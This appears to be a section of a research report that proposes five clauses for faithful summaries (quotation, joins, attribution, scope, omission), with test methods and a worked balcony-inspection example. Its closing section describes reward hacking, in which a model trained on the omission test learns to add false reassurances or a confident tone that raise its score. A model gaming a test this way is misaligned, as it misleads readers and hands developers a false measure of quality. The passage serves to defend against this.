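This report proposes the following requirement, based on the cases in the earlier sections. A compression meets it if it satisfies five clauses:

1. Quotation: quotation marks contain only text that matches the source.
2. Joins: an ellipsis marks every omission inside a quotation, and readers can see when two quoted passages come from different places.
3. Attribution: the compression keeps the speaker, the date and the voice, meaning whether people speak for themselves, play a character, joke or report somebody else's view.
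4. Scope: no claim applies more widely, or sounds more certain, than it does in the source.
5. Omission: the compression leaves out no passage of the source that would materially change a competent reader's answer to the question at hand.

The quotation clause follows Justice White's opinion in Masson's case rather than the majority's. The invented quotations in *Ars Technica* and *The New York Times* would violate it. The BBC's clip of Trump would violate the clause on joins, and the clip of Price's sermon would violate the clause on attribution.

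Many of the harder cases fall under the omission clause. It works like Rule 106, except that no opposing lawyer has to notice the missing passage. A competent reader is someone who understands the subject but knows nothing about the source beyond what the compressed version contains.

### The omission clause as a formula

Let *s* be the source and *c* the compression. Let *p*(*c*) be the probabilities that the reader gives to the possible answers after reading *c*, and let *c* + *x* be the compression with an omitted passage *x* restored. The clause requires that

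*d*(*p*(*c* + *x*), *p*(*c*)) ≤ ε

for every omitted passage *x* of at most *k* sentences. The distance *d* is the total variation distance from the study of company filings. For a yes-or-no question, it is simply the change in the probability of "yes." The tester chooses the threshold ε and the maximum length *k*.

*RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public messages, similarly defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the relevant evidence and context warrant, whether or not the individual statements are true. In the formula, *p*(*c*) represents the encouraged interpretation. Working out the warranted interpretation would require all the relevant evidence, so the clause only requires a search of the source for a short passage that would change the reader's mind. If the search finds one, an editor knows what to restore.

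The limit on length keeps the demand reasonable, since a summary usually has room for the substance of one or two sentences. But it also means that twenty omitted passages could each move the reader's answer by 0.04 in the same direction and all pass, even if together they reverse the answer. Testers should therefore also compare the reader's answers after the compression and after the full source, at least for a sample of documents.

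### Testing quotations, joins and attribution

Software can test the quotation clause by searching the source for each quoted string, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues did for medical answers. Exact and normalized matches are safe to accept.

A quotation with an ellipsis needs a further check even when both pieces match the source, because they may come from places far apart. The software can measure the gap between them, in words for a text or in seconds for a recording. A simple rule would allow an ellipsis only within a sentence and require separate quotations for anything further apart, with a few words between them to identify where each comes from. The rule would have caught the BBC's clip, whose two parts were 55 minutes apart.

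Two quoted pieces can be close together in the source and still misrepresent it when joined, for example if the only word cut between them is "not". Testers should therefore treat the words replaced by each ellipsis as an omitted passage and also check them under the omission clause.

Checking attribution requires some understanding of the source, so a judge model can read the quoted words in their original setting and record who is speaking, when and in what voice. It does this before it sees the compression, then records the same details as the compression presents them. Software or a person compares the two records. The judge needs plenty of text before the quotation, as the clip of Price's sermon shows.

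### Testing scope with paired sources

The scope clause can be tested without anyone labeling summaries by hand. The tester takes a source *s* and makes a second version, *s*′, that differs in a single qualifier. For example, "The drug may help adults with diabetes" becomes "The drug may help adults." The model shortens both versions, producing *c* and *c*′, and a reader answers the same question after each of the four texts. The compressions should differ about as much as the sources do:

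*d*(*p*(*c*), *p*(*c*′)) ≈ *d*(*p*(*s*), *p*(*s*′))

If two sources imply different answers but the model writes the same summary for both, at least one summary must be misleading.

The pairs should cover the usual ways of overstating a source. Zhang, Chen and colleagues looked for classes of overstatement in medical answers, such as applying a finding to a wider population, and each class can supply a qualifier to change. Some pairs should be controls that differ in a detail irrelevant to the question, such as the color of a building. If the reader's answer changes for these too, the model or the reader is unstable, and small differences on the real pairs mean little.

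Adeola's near-copies, each with one error, show that a language model can produce such pairs in bulk. A test of scope would need someone to check a sample by hand, because changing a qualifier in one sentence can make it contradict a later one.

### Testing omissions by adding passages back

To test the omission clause, the tester has a reader answer the question several times from the compression alone and averages the probabilities. The reader then answers again with each omitted passage restored. The reader will usually be a language model, as it was when Lee and colleagues introduced the add-back test for company filings.

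The tester also restores placebo passages of about the same length, and ε must exceed the movement they cause, which is the noise floor. A randomly chosen passage may matter to the result, which raises the floor and hides real omissions. A passage that a model has labeled irrelevant works as a placebo only if the label is right. Lee and colleagues used both types, which lets a tester check whether the two types give consistent results.

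Asking a judge model directly whether an omission is misleading takes one call instead of many readings. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) did this in a study of discussions between AI agents in which facts from a news article get lost. The judge received the article's atomic facts and a subset of them, and decided whether the subset was likely to give a reader a "significantly" incorrect understanding of the event. The paper reports that the type of fact lost matters as well as the number, because losing caveats, constraints or counterevidence can make the rest misleading even when much of the content survives. However, the judge has to decide what counts as significant, and its one- or two-sentence explanation can't be checked against a measured change in readers' answers.

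A developer who reuses an existing faithfulness judge for the omission clause should check whether its prompt forbids, allows or requests reports of omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) prints the prompt of a judge that its authors used in production to check AI-written clinical notes. The prompt states that information missing from the note is not an error and that the judge must not flag it. The researchers compared this prompt with two variants. The first only deletes the exclusion, which allows the judge to report omissions. The second also adds clinically significant omissions to the list of errors, which tells the judge to look for them.

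### Good summaries that must pass

A model could satisfy the omission clause by leaving nothing out, so the test needs a length limit, which should be the same for every model in a comparison. Lee and colleagues fixed the number of bullet points so that differences between methods would reflect what each one kept rather than how much it wrote.

The test also needs a set of short summaries that people have judged fair. If it rejects many of these, ε is too low or the placebos are poor. Without this set, a developer might respond to every failure by adding another caveat and end up with summaries that nobody wants to read.

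The source texts should vary for the same reason. *What's Left Unsaid?* draws its misleading news previews from stories that readers can interpret properly only if they know why something happened or how it will unfold. The researchers discarded simple announcements, such as dates and locations. That is a sensible way to find misleading omissions, but a test set also needs them, because a checker that flags "The library opens at nine" as misleading would be useless in practice.

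### An inspection report, tested

Suppose the organizer of a concert on Saturday, March 7, wants to know whether the audience can use the balcony of the town hall. The source is this invented report:

1. I inspected the balcony on Tuesday, March 3.
2. It has 120 seats in six rows.
3. The floor and the railing are in good condition.
4. The balcony is safe for a full audience.
5. This applies only after the town replaces the two cracked brackets under the front row.
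6. Paint is flaking off the ceiling, but that is only a matter of appearance.
7. The caretaker thinks the brackets can wait until summer.
8. I told him that they cannot.

A model gives the organizer one sentence: On March 3 the inspector wrote, "The balcony is safe for a full audience." The quotation matches the source exactly, isn't spliced together from separate passages, and has the right speaker and date. A reader who sees only this sentence gives "yes" a probability of 0.90.

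To test its scope, the tester changes sentence 5 to "This applies even before the town replaces the two cracked brackets under the front row." Readers of the full reports give "yes" a probability of 0.10 for the original and 0.85 for the changed version. The model produces the same quotation from both reports, and readers of that quotation give "yes" a probability of 0.90 each time. The model fails because the change raises the probability by 0.75 for readers of the full reports but by 0 for readers of the quotation.

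For the omission clause, the tester sets ε at 0.20 and *k* at two sentences. These are some of the results:

| Restored to the quotation | Probability of "yes" | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (second reading) | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Sentence 6, on the paint (placebo) | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Sentence 5, the condition | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Sentence 7, the caretaker's view | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Sentence 8, the inspector's reply | 0.86 | 0.04 |
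| Sentences 7 and 8 together | 0.25 | 0.65 |

The condition changes the answer 25 times as much as the placebo does. The reader still gives "yes" a probability of 0.15 because the town might replace the brackets before Saturday. The last three rows show why *k* should be at least two. Neither the caretaker's view nor the inspector's reply has much effect alone, since "they cannot" means little without the sentence before it. With both, the organizer can tell that the brackets are urgent.

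A better summary would be: "On March 3 the inspector found the balcony safe for a full audience, but only after the town replaces two cracked brackets." Its readers give "yes" a probability of 0.15. Restoring the caretaker's view raises this by 0.25, to 0.40, so the summary would fail under the formula, though most people would call it fair. The caretaker's sentence is itself misleading, because the inspector contradicts it in the next sentence.

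The formula therefore needs an exception. When restoring a passage changes the answer by more than ε, the tester restores it again with the sentence on either side and counts a violation only if the change still exceeds ε. Restoring sentences 6 to 8 gives a probability of 0.10, a change of only 0.05, so the better summary passes. Restoring the condition in sentence 5 with its neighbors still changes the answer by 0.75, so the bare quotation still fails.

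The table gives the results for other compressions of the report, with a limit of 30 words.

| Compression | Fails on |
|---|---|
| On March 3 the inspector wrote, "The balcony is safe for a full audience." | Scope, omission |
| On March 3 the inspector called the balcony "safe with new brackets." | Quotation |
| On March 3 the inspector called "the two cracked brackets under the front row … only a matter of appearance." | Joins, scope, omission |
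| On March 3 the inspector wrote that the brackets "can wait until summer." | Attribution, omission |
| On March 3 the inspector reported mixed findings on the balcony, and conditions may apply. | Omission |
| All eight sentences | Length |
| On March 3 the inspector found the balcony safe for a full audience, but only after the town replaces two cracked brackets. | Nothing |

Removing the quotation marks is enough to fix the second compression. In the third, both pieces match the source and appear in the right order, so a match that allows elisions would accept it. The join test catches it because the pieces come from different sentences, although only a few words separate them.

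A caveat protects the reader only if it contains the information that the source provides, so the vague summary about "mixed findings" doesn't satisfy the omission clause. The reader's answer is 0.50 with that summary and 0.15 when the actual condition is restored.

### Different readers, different questions

A summary can meet the requirement for the concert organizer but fail it for a painter who wants to know whether the ceiling needs work. One might object that if the result depends on the reader, meeting the requirement isn't a property of the text.

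People read summaries for a purpose. If a product has a known use, its developer can write down readers' questions in advance. For a general chatbot, the developer can use the user's question if there is one. If the user only asks for a summary, the tester needs a set of questions that typical readers would bring to such a document, and should publish the set with the results. Some readers will still have a question that nobody foresaw, and a link to the source helps them more than another caveat would.

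Results also depend on which reader is used, even when the readers are both models. On company filings, Lee and colleagues compared the simple prompt with a method that summarizes a document in separate chunks. The chunk method changed more decisions than the simple prompt when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the reader (37.0% against 33.0%), but fewer when Claude Haiku 4.5 was (23.1% against 29.9%). Asking for qualifiers helped with both readers. A developer should use several readers and trust a difference between methods only if it appears with all of them. At least one sample should use human readers, because nobody has shown that a model's probabilities change the way a person's do.

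### Choosing the threshold

Nothing in the formula determines ε. A developer under pressure could raise it until the product passes.

The noise floor sets a lower limit on ε, and the summaries that must pass and those that must fail narrow the range further. In the balcony example, any ε between 0.05 and 0.35 accepts the good summary and rejects both the bare quotation and the vague summary. The range will rarely be this wide for real documents. The threshold should also depend on the stakes, since a change of 0.10 matters more for a drug dose than for a film review. Courts have the same difficulty deciding what counts as "material" and leave it to a judge or jury. A numerical threshold at least lets outsiders see when a company has raised it.

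### The cost of searching the source

Checking every short passage takes far more work than reading the source once. A source of 500 sentences contains 999 passages of one or two consecutive sentences. If the reader answers three times for each passage, checking one summary requires almost 3,000 short readings.

Developers could run the full search on a sample of a few hundred documents before a release. In daily use, a model could read the source once and pick out the ten passages that seem most likely to limit the summary's claims. Testing these and ten placebos, with three answers for each, would take 60 readings. The shortlist may miss some limiting passages, and developers could use the full search results from the sample to measure how often this happens.

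The audited method that Lee and colleagues tested cost $9.07 for 300 filings, or about three cents each, compared with $6.69 for the simple prompt. But it searched the source only where two summaries disagreed, so it would miss a caveat that both left out.

In the commercial forecasting system that used this method, a summary that changes the decision goes through the audit. If the discrepancy remains, the system keeps the original document. A chatbot could similarly show the relevant page of the source whenever it can't produce a short summary that passes.

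### Sources that are misleading themselves

A compression can meet all five clauses and still mislead the reader because the source itself is misleading. *AuditFraudBench* (2026) collected company disclosures that give investors a distorted picture without stating anything explicitly false. For example, a company might credit its growth to customer demand without mentioning that it recorded sales too early or pushed more goods onto distributors than they could sell. The people who labeled these disclosures needed evidence from enforcement actions or corrected accounts to recognize the problem. The add-back test can't detect it because no passage in the filing would reveal it.

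The requirement covers whether a summary is faithful to its source, not whether the source is correct. Attribution limits the harm from an incorrect source, since "the company credits customer demand" is accurate even if "demand drove growth" is false. If the model has contrary evidence, OpenAI's rule against withholding material information would require it to say so. The model should put that evidence outside the summary and name where it came from, so that readers can distinguish it from what the company wrote.

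### Models trained to pass

Developers may use the tests to train models as well as to measure them, and a model trained on a score can learn to raise it in unwanted ways. For example, Hou and Chen's model wrote far more false introductions when they trained it without a reward for accuracy, and its search score barely fell.

The omission clause has a similar weakness. A model could learn to add sentences such as "Nothing else in the report affects this conclusion," which would make readers less likely to change their answer when the omitted condition is restored. The summary would then score better while being more misleading. An ordinary faithfulness check would catch that sentence, because the source doesn't support it. A confident tone might have the same effect without adding a false statement, and no faithfulness check would detect it.

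Developers can make such tricks less rewarding by testing with readers and questions not used in training, and by replacing both regularly. They should also have people read some of the best-scoring summaries along with their sources. If seeing the sources changes these people's answers more than the test predicted, the model has learned to satisfy the test's reader rather than to preserve the context.
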